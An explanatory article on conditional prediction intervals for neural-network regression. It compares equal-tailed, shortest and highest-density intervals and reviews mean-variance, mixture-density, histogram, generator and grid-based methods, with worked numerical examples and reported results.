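# Conditional prediction intervals for neural networks: how they are built and tested

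## What is a conditional prediction interval, and how does it differ from a marginal one?

A prediction interval is a range of values that should contain a future outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The interval is conditional if that probability holds for the particular input, such as a specific patient or house, and marginal if it holds only on average over all the inputs that may occur. A marginal interval can contain 90% of outcomes overall and still miss far more than 10% of outcomes for one kind of patient.

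A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which are fitted to examples of inputs and outcomes during training. In regression, where the outcome is a number, the usual network outputs one value per input. Heskes, in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, describes that value as an estimate of the mean outcome at the input. Suppose a network outputs a blood pressure of 125 for each of two patients. Nine in ten people with the first patient's measurements have a pressure between 120 and 130, while nine in ten people with the second patient's measurements have a pressure between 100 and 150. Even if both means are exactly right, a doctor who sees only 125 cannot tell which patient has the wider range.

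Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021) use the effect of a drug as an example in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*. They argue that a single predicted effect is not enough to act on, because the person deciding needs the plausible range of effects for that specific patient. More training data would not supply this range, because a better estimate of the mean still doesn't show how far individual outcomes scatter around it.

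### The conditional distribution and its quantiles

Let X stand for the input and Y for the outcome, both random, and let x and y stand for particular values of them. The conditional distribution function

F(y|x) = P(Y ≤ y | X = x)

is the probability that the outcome is at most y when the input is x. For a fixed x it climbs from 0 to 1 as y increases, steeply where outcomes are common and slowly where they are rare. Its inverse is the conditional quantile: F⁻¹(p|x) is the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability p when the input is x. The conditional median, for instance, is F⁻¹(0.5|x). Where F has a jump or a flat stretch the inverse is ambiguous, and Wu and Politis (2025), in *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks*, settle the matter by taking the smallest y at which F(y|x) reaches p.

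The user then chooses a non-coverage level α, the probability that the outcome falls outside the interval. Setting α = 0.1 gives a 90% interval. The simplest construction cuts half of α from each end of the distribution:

C(x) = [F⁻¹(α/2|x), F⁻¹(1 − α/2|x)].

Statisticians call this the equal-tailed interval. At α = 0.1 it runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. Whatever x is, the outcome lands inside the interval with probability 90%, and below or above it with probability 5% each. If the outcome at x has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), the interval is μ(x) ± 1.64σ(x), since 1.64 is the 95% quantile of the standard normal distribution. The outcomes for the two patients above would then have standard deviations of about 3 and 15.

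All this assumes we know the true F(y|x). In practice we don't, so networks must estimate it from data. Researchers call the interval built from the true quantiles the oracle interval and use it as the target for practical methods.

### The shortest interval and the highest-density region

The equal-tailed interval is only one of infinitely many intervals with the same coverage. For a continuous distribution any starting point between the 0% and the 10% quantile will do at α = 0.1, provided the interval ends 90 percentage points higher. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, compare the ways of choosing among them. The shortest interval is the pair of ends l and u that solves

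minimise u − l subject to F(u|x) − F(l|x) ≥ 1 − α.

The shortest interval can never be longer than the equal-tailed interval, because the equal-tailed interval is one of the candidates. The two coincide when the density of the outcome (the slope of F, written f(y|x), which measures how concentrated outcomes are near y) is symmetric with a single peak. They differ when the density is skewed. Brehmer and Gneiting consider an outcome that cannot be negative and whose density decreases steadily as the outcome increases from zero. The shortest interval then starts at zero, where outcomes are most common. The equal-tailed interval leaves out the lowest 5% of outcomes, which span a short range, so it must extend far into the thin upper tail to cover the same share of outcomes.

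A highest-density region need not be a single interval. It consists of every y at which f(y|x) is at or above a threshold t(x), with the threshold set as high as possible while the region still contains the outcome with probability 1 − α. Braun, Jordan and Bach (2026), in *Super-Level-Set Regression*, give this definition and note that no other region with the same coverage is smaller. If part of a region had a lower density than an equally long stretch outside it, swapping the two would raise the coverage without adding length, and no such swap is left once everything inside is at least as dense as everything outside. O'Neill (2022) points out that, for a continuous density, the boundaries of the region then all lie at the same density level. If the density has one peak, the region is the shortest interval, but with several peaks it may split into several pieces. Sampson and Chan (2024),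 in *Highest Probability Density Conformal Regions*, propose a method that can produce either form, depending on the data.

Three distributions show how the constructions differ at α = 0.1. The first is an exponential distribution with mean 1, which is skewed, with a density that is highest at zero and falls steadily from there. The second has two equal peaks, with half of the outcomes drawn from a normal distribution around 10 and half from one around 30, each with standard deviation 2. The third has the same two normal distributions, but 80% of the outcomes come from the one around 10 and 20% from the one around 30.

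| Distribution of the outcome | Equal-tailed interval | Shortest interval | Highest-density region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed (exponential) | 0.05 to 3.00, length 2.94 | 0 to 2.30, length 2.30 | 0 to 2.30, length 2.30 |
| Two equal peaks | 7.4 to 32.6, length 25.1 | 7.4 to 32.6, length 25.1 | 6.7 to 13.3 and 26.7 to 33.3, total 13.2 |
| Two unequal peaks | 6.9 to 31.3, length 24.4 | 6.6 to 30.9, length 24.3 | 6.1 to 13.9 and 27.9 to 32.1, total 12.0 |

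Skewness alone makes the equal-tailed interval 28% longer than necessary. Two peaks lengthen both kinds of interval about equally, because each has to include the empty region between the peaks.

Equal tails can lengthen the interval even more on data. In *Conformal Prediction using Conditional Histograms*, Sesia and Romano (2021) compared two methods on simulated skewed outcomes, using the same deep network for both. One method was designed to find the shortest interval, and its intervals ran from the 0% to the 90% quantile. The other was designed to run from the 5% to the 95% quantile. Both reached 90% coverage, on average and at individual inputs, but the average length was 3.2 for the first method and 5.2 for the second.

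Researchers disagree about whether to go further and report separate pieces. Braun and colleagues regard the single equal-tailed interval as needlessly wide whenever outcomes are skewed or have several peaks. Sesia and Romano defend the single interval as more useful in practice. A physician can work with a forecast that a patient's blood pressure will lie between 120 and 129. Splitting that range into five pieces, separated by gaps narrower than one unit, would not change any decision, and the physician could not tell whether the gaps were real or an accident of fitting. This example favors their case because its gaps are so small. In the table's example with two equal peaks, the stretch from 14 to 26 takes up nearly half of the single interval but contains only about 2% of the outcomes, which a user would probably want to know.

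Equal-tailed intervals also remain common for technical reasons. Many loss functions have an average that is smallest exactly when the forecaster reports the correct equal-tailed interval. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that no such function exists for the shortest interval over several broad classes of distributions, though they left open the case of mixtures of normal distributions. Training or ranking methods by a loss therefore cannot reliably steer them towards the shortest interval. Equal-tailed intervals can also be converted between scales. Converting the equal-tailed interval for the logarithm of a price back to prices gives the equal-tailed interval for the price, because its endpoints are still the same quantiles. The shortest interval generally lacks this property because the conversion doesn't preserve lengths.

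### Error in the outcome and error in the network

A prediction interval, which is for the outcome, is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, which is for the true function, here the mean outcome μ(x). If someone rolls a fair die thousands of times, the confidence interval for its mean shrinks to a narrow range around 3.5. The next roll can still be anything from 1 to 6, so more rolls will not narrow the prediction interval.

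Heskes separates the two by splitting the error of a prediction. If μ̂(x) is the network's output, then

Y − μ̂(x) = [μ(x) − μ̂(x)] + ε,

where ε is noise with mean zero. The confidence interval concerns the bracket, the distance between the true function and the network. The prediction interval has to allow for the bracket and the noise together, and so it encloses the confidence interval.

The two terms correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. Noise uncertainty, often called aleatoric, is the spread of outcomes that would remain even if the true distribution were known. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from estimating that distribution from limited data with an imperfect network, so more data and better models reduce it. In *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) trace model uncertainty to two causes: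 the network may be unable to represent the true function, and training may not find the best function the network can represent. They consider the second the main cause, since large networks can approximate nearly any function.

Noise is heteroscedastic when its spread depends on the input, as it does for the two patients with standard deviations of 3 and 15. Heteroscedastic noise makes conditional intervals worth building. If the noise had the same spread and distribution shape at every input, a band of constant width around the true mean would work equally well for all inputs.

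Wu and Politis warn that replacing F with an estimate in the formula C(x) = [F⁻¹(α/2|x), F⁻¹(1 − α/2|x)] usually gives an interval that contains the outcome too rarely, because the interval doesn't allow for model uncertainty, the error in the estimate. For the same error in the network, the shortfall is larger where the noise is smaller. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation 3, and the network's error at x, over repeated training on fresh data, is normal with standard deviation 1 and independent of the noise. The variances add up to 10, so an interval of ±4.93, which would contain the outcome 90% of the time if there were only noise, contains it 88% of the time. If the noise has a standard deviation of only 1, the corresponding interval of ±1.64 contains the outcome about 76% of the time.

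### Two meanings of 90%

For a given rule C that assigns an interval to every input, the coverage at x is

c(x) = P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x).

If the interval runs from l(x) to u(x) and the outcome is continuous, this is just F(u(x)|x) − F(l(x)|x). The rule has conditional coverage at level 1 − α if c(x) ≥ 1 − α at every x. It has marginal coverage at that level if

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

with X now random as well. The law of total probability connects the two:

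P(Y ∈ C(X)) = E[c(X)].

Marginal coverage is the average of conditional coverage over the inputs, each weighted by how often it occurs. If the conditional coverage c(x) is at least 90% at every input, marginal coverage must be at least 90% too. But 90% marginal coverage does not guarantee 90% conditional coverage. For example, a rule that returns the whole number line for 90% of inputs and an empty set for the other 10% has exactly 90% marginal coverage, even though its output is useless at every input.

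The same equation limits how low coverage can fall in a group. Suppose a group makes up a share w of the inputs. If the intervals never miss outside the group, all the allowed misses can fall inside it, and its miss rate can reach α/w. At α = 0.1, marginal coverage can stay at 90% while coverage falls to 80% in a group of half the inputs, 50% in a group of one fifth, and zero in a group of one tenth. Smaller groups have weaker protection, and data for them are often scarce.

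Feldman and colleagues simulated a population of this sort, with 80% of the inputs in a majority group and 20% in a minority group whose outcomes were more dispersed. Marginal coverage of 90% would allow, for example, 95% coverage in the majority and 70% in the minority. They trained a network to estimate the 5% and 95% quantiles, with group membership among its inputs, and chose the stage of training that did best on separate validation data. The network learned that the minority was harder to predict, and its intervals had an average length of 6.45 there, compared with 1.55 in the majority. Yet they covered only 80% of majority outcomes and 68% of minority outcomes, below the 90% target in each group and therefore overall.

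Marginal and conditional coverage also differ in what they treat as random. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (2019) explains that coverage is called "marginal" because the probability treats every variable as random, including the data used to build the intervals. A marginal guarantee is therefore an average over possible data sets as well as inputs, and it does not promise 90% coverage for the one network a user has trained. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) similarly contrasts marginal coverage, which averages over the held-out data and the new input, with conditional coverage, which has to hold at each observed input separately.

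Researchers can nonetheless guarantee marginal coverage. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show how to do so for independent draws from any distribution, however poor the model. When inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution and still return informative intervals. Sesia and Romano therefore aim for guaranteed marginal coverage, approximate conditional coverage, and intervals as narrow as those two allow. *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals* (2026) has the same aims.

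### An example with two noise levels

Suppose the noise is normal, with standard deviation 1 on half of the inputs (the quiet half) and 3 on the other half (the noisy half). We know the mean exactly, so there is no model uncertainty, and we set α = 0.1.

The conditional intervals, taken directly from the quantiles, are ±1.64 around the mean on the quiet half and ±4.93 on the noisy half. Their lengths are 3.29 and 9.87, which average 6.58. They have 90% coverage on each half, and so 90% overall.

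Now suppose a user wants one constant interval, ±k, for all inputs. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the coverage is 2Φ(k) − 1 on the quiet half and 2Φ(k/3) − 1 on the noisy half. Setting the average of the two to 0.9 gives

Φ(k) + Φ(k/3) = 1.9.

The solution is k ≈ 3.85, which makes the first term almost 1 and the second 0.90. The interval has length 7.7. It covers almost 100% of outcomes on the quiet half and about 80% on the noisy half, which is almost the lowest coverage possible for half of the inputs when marginal coverage is 90%. It is also 17% longer on average than the conditional intervals, because it is longer than necessary on the quiet half.

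Among rules with 90% marginal coverage, the one with the shortest average length is not necessarily the closest to conditional coverage. In the example, the density at the ends of the conditional intervals is three times as high on the quiet half as on the noisy half. Moving a little length from the noisy half to the quiet half therefore gains more coverage than it loses, and both intervals can then be shortened slightly while keeping 90% marginal coverage. The average length is smallest when the densities at the ends are equal, which happens at ±2.04 on the quiet half and ±4.22 on the noisy half.

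| Rule | Quiet half | Noisy half | Coverage, quiet half | Coverage, noisy half | Marginal coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional intervals | ±1.64 | ±4.93 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 6.58 |
| One constant interval | ±3.85 | ±3.85 | almost 100% | 80% | 90% | 7.7 |
| Smallest average length | ±2.04 | ±4.22 | 96% | 84% | 90% | 6.27 |

The last rule achieves the same marginal coverage as the conditional intervals with a shorter average length, by covering the noisy half too seldom. Braun and colleagues similarly criticise earlier work that minimises the size of prediction regions for requiring coverage only on average rather than at each input.

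Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a standard procedure that puts a band of constant width around any fitted model. They call it simple and natural, but far from ideal when the noise changes with the input. Sluijterman and colleagues give a similar example, in which the true function is zero everywhere, the noise varies with the input, and the noise estimate is constant and correct on average. The resulting 68% intervals contained 65% of the points. They were too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others, which could not be seen from the overall percentage.

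### Training, calibration and test sets

With real data, F(y|x) and c(x) are both unknown, and researchers commonly divide their labelled examples into three separate sets. They use the training set to fit the network's weights. They then adjust the intervals using the calibration set, which the network has not seen in training. They use the test set only to measure how the finished intervals perform.

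For each test point, the researcher records a coverage indicator, which is 1 if the interval contained the outcome and 0 if it did not. The mean of these indicators estimates marginal coverage and would be near 0.9 for all three rules in the table. Estimating c(x) is much harder because an input with continuous measurements, such as a patient's exact age, weight and blood values, normally occurs only once in the test set. With a single 0 or 1, the researcher can hardly tell whether coverage at that input is 80% or 99%.

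## How does a network estimate the conditional distribution?

Training is also difficult because inputs rarely repeat, so a researcher cannot collect many outcomes at x and compute their quantiles. A network instead uses the same weights for every input, so outcomes at similar inputs affect its estimate at x. The researcher has to choose what the network's outputs represent and which loss to train them with.

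A common loss is the negative log-likelihood. If the network's outputs define a density f̂(y|x), the loss for one training example is −ln f̂(y|x), which is small when the density is high at the observed outcome. Averaged over the outcomes at x, the loss is smallest when f̂ is the true density. The network can reach that minimum only if its outputs can represent the true density, so the choice of outputs matters. Two distributions from the previous section are useful test cases: the exponential with mean 1, whose equal-tailed 90% interval is 0.05 to 3.00, and the distribution with two equal peaks at 10 and 30, whose interval is 7.4 to 32.6.

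### A mean and a variance

Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, gave the network two outputs, a mean μ̂(x) and a variance σ̂²(x), and assumed that outcomes are normal around the mean. The variance output passes through an exponential function, which keeps it positive. The loss for the example (x, y) is

½ [ (y − μ̂(x))² / σ̂²(x) + ln σ̂²(x) + ln 2π ].

The first term penalises errors that are large relative to the estimated spread, and the second penalises a large spread. If the variance is constant, the method fits μ̂ by minimising squared error, as in ordinary regression. The 90% interval is μ̂(x) ± 1.64σ̂(x). Researchers can also use other families of distributions. *Halo* (2026) also gives the loss for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. If its scale is b, the 90% interval is μ̂ ± 2.30b.

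The training data don't include the true variances, so the network has to learn them from its own errors. For a fixed mean, the average loss is smallest when σ̂² equals the average squared error, so the squared training errors act as targets for the variance output. If the network overfits, its predicted mean partly fits the noise in the training outcomes. Its training errors are then smaller than its errors on new data, and it underestimates the variance.

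In *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise*, Bishop and Qazaz start with the simplest case, a single mean and variance fitted to N draws from one normal distribution. The maximum-likelihood variance is, on average, (N − 1)/N times the true variance. Fitting one mean lowers the estimate only slightly, but a network fits many parameters and can lower it much more. In a linear model with half as many coefficients as data points, the average squared training error is about half the noise variance. A nominal 90% interval based on that error covers only about 75% of outcomes, even if its centre is exactly right. If a network's fitted curve passes exactly through a training point, the estimated variance there can shrink to zero.

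Bishop and Qazaz generated 100 data sets of 10 points each, with noise that grew as the input moved away from zero, and fitted small models to them. Maximum likelihood systematically underestimated the noise. Its log-likelihood on new data averaged −17.1 per point, even after they left out the most extreme failures. A Bayesian method, which averaged over plausible mean functions when estimating the variance, reached −1.38.

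Nix and Weigend guarded against the problem by splitting their data in half. They trained the mean on one half with ordinary squared error, then froze it and trained the variance on the mean's squared errors in the other half. Finally, they split the data again and trained all the weights together. On simulated data with normal noise, 94.6% of 100,000 new outcomes fell within two estimated standard deviations of the predicted mean, close to the 95.4% for an exact normal distribution. On measurements of a laser's intensity, the share was 94.9% on the training data but only 88.0% on new data, where the mean squared error was more than ten times as large. They had interpolated 1,000 observations to about 31,000 examples before splitting them, so the two halves were nearly identical, which probably hid much of the overfitting.

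The variance can also come out too large. In the loss above, each example moves the predicted mean in proportion to its error divided by σ̂²(x), so examples with a high estimated variance count for less. Nix and Weigend regard this weighting as a benefit because it stops noisy examples from spoiling the fit elsewhere, and *Halo* presents evidence that learning the spread improves point forecasts. Early in training, however, an error may be large only because the network has not yet learned that part of the function. The network then estimates a high variance there and learns little more about the region. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) reviews earlier work that attributes inaccurate means and inflated variances to this kind of training, and *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a modified loss. Training the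 mean by plain squared error avoids this problem, but *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* warns that the features learned this way may not support good variance predictions.

A mean-variance network can only predict a distribution with one symmetric peak, and neither perfect training nor more data would change this. Fitted to the exponential distribution, it gives the interval −0.64 to 2.64. This covers 93% of outcomes, but it includes impossible negative values, and all the outcomes it misses lie above it. For the two equal peaks, the interval is 3.2 to 36.8, which contains almost every outcome but is a third longer than the equal-tailed interval.

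### A mixture of normal distributions

Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, replaced the single normal distribution with a weighted sum of several:

f̂(y|x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) N(y; μₖ(x), σₖ²(x)),

where N is the normal density. With m components and a single numerical outcome, the network has 3m outputs. A softmax function, which exponentiates the raw outputs and divides each by their sum, makes the weights πₖ positive and lets them add up to 1. The loss is again −ln f̂(y|x).

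The mixture's distribution function is F̂(y|x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) Φ((y − μₖ(x))/σₖ(x)). The interval's endpoints are the values of y where F̂ equals 5% and 95%. The inverse of F̂ has no simple formula, but F̂ always increases with y, so repeatedly halving the range that contains each endpoint will locate it. Users who prefer a highest-density region, possibly in several pieces, can compute one from the mixture's density.

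Bishop notes that, with enough components and a large enough network, the mixture can approximate any conditional density as closely as desired. Two components reproduce the two-peaked example exactly. The exponential is harder to approximate because its density jumps from nothing to its maximum at zero, while every normal component puts some probability below zero. A finite mixture also has tails no heavier than those of its widest component, so it may understate the chance of extreme outcomes.

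A mixture can represent several peaks, but training may not find them. Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, report that training by likelihood converges slowly and suffers from mode collapse, in which the fitted mixture loses some of the peaks in the data. Their alternative objective converged up to ten times faster with almost no extra computation.

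Components can also become too narrow. The exponential output that Bishop expected to prevent a variance of zero can still bring σₖ arbitrarily close to zero. As a component centred on one training outcome narrows, the likelihood of that outcome rises without limit. *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse* (2026) therefore uses an eight-component network with a fixed lower limit on the spread. It also adds a penalty that pulls the average squared error, relative to the predicted variance, towards the value it would have if the variances were right.

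### Probabilities over bins

A network can also treat regression as classification. *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses* (2018) divides a fixed range of outcomes into bins of equal width, and a softmax layer outputs a probability hᵢ(x) for each bin. *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (2024) studies the same design further. The density inside a bin is its probability divided by its width. Training minimises the cross-entropy

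−Σᵢ qᵢ ln hᵢ(x),

where q is a target distribution built from the observed outcome. If q puts all its weight on the bin that contains the outcome, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the histogram, apart from a constant. Its average at x is smallest when each hᵢ(x) is the true probability of the bin.

Summing the bin probabilities from the left gives F̂ at the bin edges, and linear interpolation gives its values between them. Suppose the network has learned the exponential distribution perfectly, with bins half a unit wide. Then F̂ is 0.39 at 0.5, 0.918 at 2.5 and 0.950 at 3.0. Interpolation gives an interval from 0.06 to 3.00, almost the same as the true one.

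However, cross-entropy ignores the order of the bins. *Distribution Learning for Molecular Regression* (2024) shows two predicted histograms with the same loss, even though one is much closer to the true value. A common remedy is to spread the target over neighbouring bins by centring a narrow normal distribution on the observed outcome. *From Regression to Classification* (2025) does this for molecular energies and uses the mean of the histogram as its prediction.

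Smoothing causes more trouble when the goal is an interval, because the network learns the average target at x, which is the true distribution blurred by the smoothing. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1 and the smoothing has standard deviation 0.5, a nominal 90% interval covers about 93% of outcomes. *Distribution Learning for Molecular Regression* instead adds a penalty on the distance between the histogram's mean and the outcome. The average absolute distance is smallest when the histogram's mean equals the median outcome, so for skewed outcomes this penalty pulls the histogram away from the true distribution.

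Bins can represent skewness, several peaks and empty gaps, but no detail finer than a bin's width. They assign zero density outside the chosen range. *Uncertainty Quantification in Melody Estimation using Histogram Representation* (2025) treats bins of equal width over a continuous range as a requirement. But *Distribution Learning for Molecular Regression* used bins of unequal width, chosen to be equally probable under a reference distribution, and got its best results with a normal reference.

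### Samples from a conditional generator

A conditional generator takes the input x and random noise η and returns one simulated outcome G(η, x), rather than a density or probabilities. *Wasserstein Generative Learning of Conditional Distribution* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) starts from a lemma that there is always a G whose outputs follow the conditional distribution of the outcome given x. For a single numerical outcome and standard normal noise, one such function is G(η, x) = F⁻¹(Φ(η)|x), where F is the conditional distribution function of the outcome and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This works because Φ(η) is uniform between 0 and 1. The network has to approximate such a function without knowing F.

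Without a density there is no likelihood to maximise, so Liu and colleagues train a second network D, which takes an input and an outcome and returns a number. Over the training data they compute

average of D(xᵢ, G(ηᵢ, xᵢ)) − average of D(xᵢ, yᵢ).

Training adjusts D to make this difference large and G to make it small. If D's output can change no faster than its inputs, the largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of simulated and real pairs. This is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It is zero only if the two joint distributions match, in which case G's conditional distribution is also correct.

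For α = 0.1, one can generate 10,000 outcomes at x, sort them and take the 500th and 9,500th as the ends of the interval. *Statistical analysis of Wasserstein GANs with applications to time series forecasting* (2020) defines its intervals this way and proves, under its assumptions, that the estimated distribution function approaches the true one as the training data and the generated samples both grow. With 10,000 samples, the lower end will usually lie between the 4.6% and 5.4% quantiles of the generator's distribution. With 200, it could lie anywhere from about the 2% to the 8% quantile. Generating more samples takes little compute, but it does not correct errors in the generator.

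Liu and colleagues bound those errors by a quantity proportional to n^(−1/(d+q)), where n is the number of training examples, d the number of input variables and q the number of outcome variables. With eleven inputs and one outcome, halving the bound requires 4,096 times as much data. They prove that the bound shrinks faster for data that lie on a lower-dimensional set. Both bounds apply to the error averaged over inputs, so they do not guarantee an accurate interval at a particular x.

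Generators can represent distributions that are skewed, have several peaks, or have no density because exact values recur. A continuous generator with normal noise always gives the gap between two peaks some probability, but this can be very small if the generator's output changes steeply across the gap. Trained generators can also produce too little spread. *Wasserstein Generative Regression* (2023) compared its method with a conditional Wasserstein generator on medical scans with 383 input variables, drawing 10,000 outcomes for each of 200 test inputs. The conditional Wasserstein generator produced more peaked distributions, and its intervals covered fewer test outcomes.

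### One network per grid point

Wu and Politis estimate F(y|x) itself at a list of fixed values of y. Quantile regression, which learns the ends of the interval directly, fixes a probability and estimates the outcome that goes with it. Wu and Politis fix the outcome and estimate the probability. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Place g equally spaced grid points q₁, …, q_g between the smallest and the largest training outcome.
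2. For each grid point qⱼ, replace every training outcome by Zⱼ, which is 1 if the outcome is at most qⱼ and 0 otherwise, and train a separate network on these targets with squared loss.
3. At the input of interest, collect the g estimates and repair them so that they never fall as y increases.
4. Choose two grid points whose repaired probabilities differ by at least 1 − α.

The squared loss recovers F(y|x) because of a short calculation. Write p for F(qⱼ|x), the probability that Zⱼ is 1, and h for the network's output at x. The average loss there is

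p(1 − h)² + (1 − p)h² = (h − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the network, so the best output is h = p. More generally, as Bishop also derives, squared loss leads to the conditional average of the target, and the average of a 0/1 target is a probability. Wu and Politis prefer this loss to the pinball loss of quantile regression because they consider it better suited to gradient descent.

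The g networks are trained separately, so the estimate at 115 can be lower than the estimate at 110, even though a distribution function never decreases. An estimate can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. Wu and Politis offer three corrections. The first moves from left to right and replaces each value with the largest so far. The second moves from right to left and replaces each value with the smallest so far. The third averages the results of the first two. All three keep the values between 0 and 1.

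### Reading a 90% interval off the grid

Suppose the networks give the following probabilities for one patient's blood pressure. The estimates rise everywhere except between 110 and 115.

| Grid point | Raw estimate | Largest so far, from the left | Smallest so far, from the right | Average of the two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 105 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
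| 110 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.055 |
| 115 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.055 |
| 120 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 125 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 130 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 135 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 140 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 145 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The raw estimates cross 5% three times, so they do not define a 5% quantile. With the averaged estimates, an equal-tailed interval runs from 105, the last grid point with a probability of at most 5%, to 140, the first with a probability of at least 95%. Its estimated coverage is 96% − 3% = 93%.

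The shortest interval with an estimated coverage of at least 90% is 115 to 140, which has a coverage of 0.96 − 0.055 = 0.905. This result depends on the repair. With the left-to-right repair alone, the estimate at 115 would be 0.07, so the coverage of 115 to 140 would drop to 89% and the shortest interval would become 115 to 145.

The grid can represent any distribution shape no finer than its spacing. Two peaks, for example, appear as two steep climbs with a flat stretch between them. However, Wu and Politis's method always returns a single interval, which cannot extend beyond the smallest and largest training outcomes.

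### How the interval allows for estimation error

One could also interpolate between the grid points and use the estimated 5% and 95% quantiles as the ends, here about 109 and 139. This is the plain plug-in interval from the previous section, which usually covers too little. The shape of the distribution makes the shortfall worse. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, and the estimated upper end is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. An end that is too high adds 3.4 percentage points of coverage, while one that is too low removes 7.6, because outcomes are more common nearer the centre. If the same happens at the lower end, average coverage falls from 90% to about 86%, even though neither end is biased.

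Wu and Politis compensate by moving the ends of the interval outwards. Choosing grid points at or beyond the estimated quantiles already widens it slightly. For a wider interval, they find the lower end with the left-to-right repair, which gives the higher probabilities, and the upper end with the right-to-left repair, which gives the lower ones. Another version moves each end of the equal-tailed interval outwards by one more grid point. In the example, this interval runs from 100 to 145 and has an estimated coverage of 97%.

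Wu and Politis call this widening "calibration", but point out that they don't mean the usual checking or adjusting of predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. The amount of widening depends on the grid and the repair, not on errors measured on a held-out calibration set.

### What the theorems assume

Wu and Politis prove that the coverage at every input x is at least 1 − α in the limit of infinite training data. They assume that the outcome is a uniformly continuous function of the input and of noise that is independent of the input, that F(y|x) changes continuously with x, and that inputs and outcomes stay within fixed bounds. The density of the inputs must also be positive everywhere in their range, and the networks must get deeper in a prescribed way as the training data grows.

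One step of the proof does not seem fully justified. An earlier theorem shows that the squared error of each network, averaged over inputs, goes to zero, and Wu and Politis conclude from this that the error goes to zero at every input. But the average can go to zero while the error at one input stays large, as long as the region of large error keeps shrinking. Ruling this out would require a further condition, such as a limit on how sharply the fitted networks can vary.

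Another theorem shows that, under two strong assumptions, the interval with the extra step has coverage of at least 1 − α at every input from a finite sample. Training must find essentially the best network of the chosen size for every grid point, and the true F must rise between neighbouring grid points by more than the networks' largest error. The extra step is then always big enough to make up for the error. Wu and Politis describe this guarantee as hardly achievable in practice. The rises between grid points cannot add up to more than 1, so with 200 points the smallest rise is at most half a percentage point, and rises in the tails are far smaller. The networks' errors would have to be smaller than the smallest rise at every input.

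### Results on simulated data and on wine

Wu and Politis simulated six populations with five input variables. The spread of the noise was constant in three and varied with the inputs in the other three, and within each set the noise was normal, heavy-tailed or skewed. They aimed for 95% coverage with 200 grid points and repeated each experiment 500 times. The benchmark used one network for the mean of Y and another for the mean of Y², obtained the variance from the two, and assumed a normal distribution. The table gives average coverage and length for 2,000 training examples and networks with two layers of 10 units.

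| Noise | Normal benchmark | Grid, shortest interval | Grid, equal-tailed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, normal | 91.6%, length 4.27 | 93.1%, length 4.17 | 95.1%, length 4.66 |
| Constant, heavy-tailed | 92.1%, length 5.27 | 93.2%, length 5.56 | 95.1%, length 6.34 |
| Constant, skewed | 92.3%, length 4.83 | 93.5%, length 3.95 | 95.4%, length 4.52 |
| Heteroscedastic, normal | 94.4%, length 9.05 | 94.1%, length 7.36 | 96.1%, length 8.58 |
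| Heteroscedastic, heavy-tailed | 93.8%, length 10.58 | 93.9%, length 9.86 | 95.9%, length 11.58 |
| Heteroscedastic, skewed | 96.6%, length 11.86 | 94.0%, length 7.06 | 95.8%, length 8.78 |

The equal-tailed version reached 95% coverage in all six cases, but its intervals were too long. With constant normal noise, the oracle interval has length 3.92, and the equal-tailed intervals were 19% longer, falling to 9% longer with 10,000 training examples. With heteroscedastic normal noise, the oracle intervals average 5.88, and the excess was 46%, falling to 22% with 10,000 examples. The benchmark's intervals for constant normal noise were also longer than the oracle interval, yet they had only 91.6% coverage because their centres and widths were wrong at individual inputs.

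Larger networks made both methods worse with 2,000 examples. With 50 units per layer and constant normal noise, the benchmark's coverage fell to 88.7%, while the equal-tailed grid intervals lengthened to 5.95 and covered 96.8%. The repair probably explains why overfitting lengthened the grid intervals. One estimate that is far too high in the lower tail raises the left-to-right values at every later grid point, which moves the lower end of the interval further out.

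Wu and Politis could compute the coverage at each test input from 5,000 simulated outcomes because they knew the simulated populations. But they published only the averages over inputs, so the table does not show how close the method comes to conditional coverage.

They also predicted the quality scores of wines from eleven chemical measurements, with about 200 training examples for each colour. For red wine, the equal-tailed intervals with 12 grid points covered 95.2% of 1,120 test wines and had an average length of 2.62 points. Intervals from the generator of Liu and colleagues also covered 95.2%, but their average length was 3.37 points. These results overstate how well all the methods perform, because Wu and Politis chose the grid size, and the noise dimension for the generators, that worked best on the test wines. They report that the generators' coverage depended strongly on the noise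 dimension. The grid method's coverage varied less, from 93.0% to 96.8% over six grid sizes.

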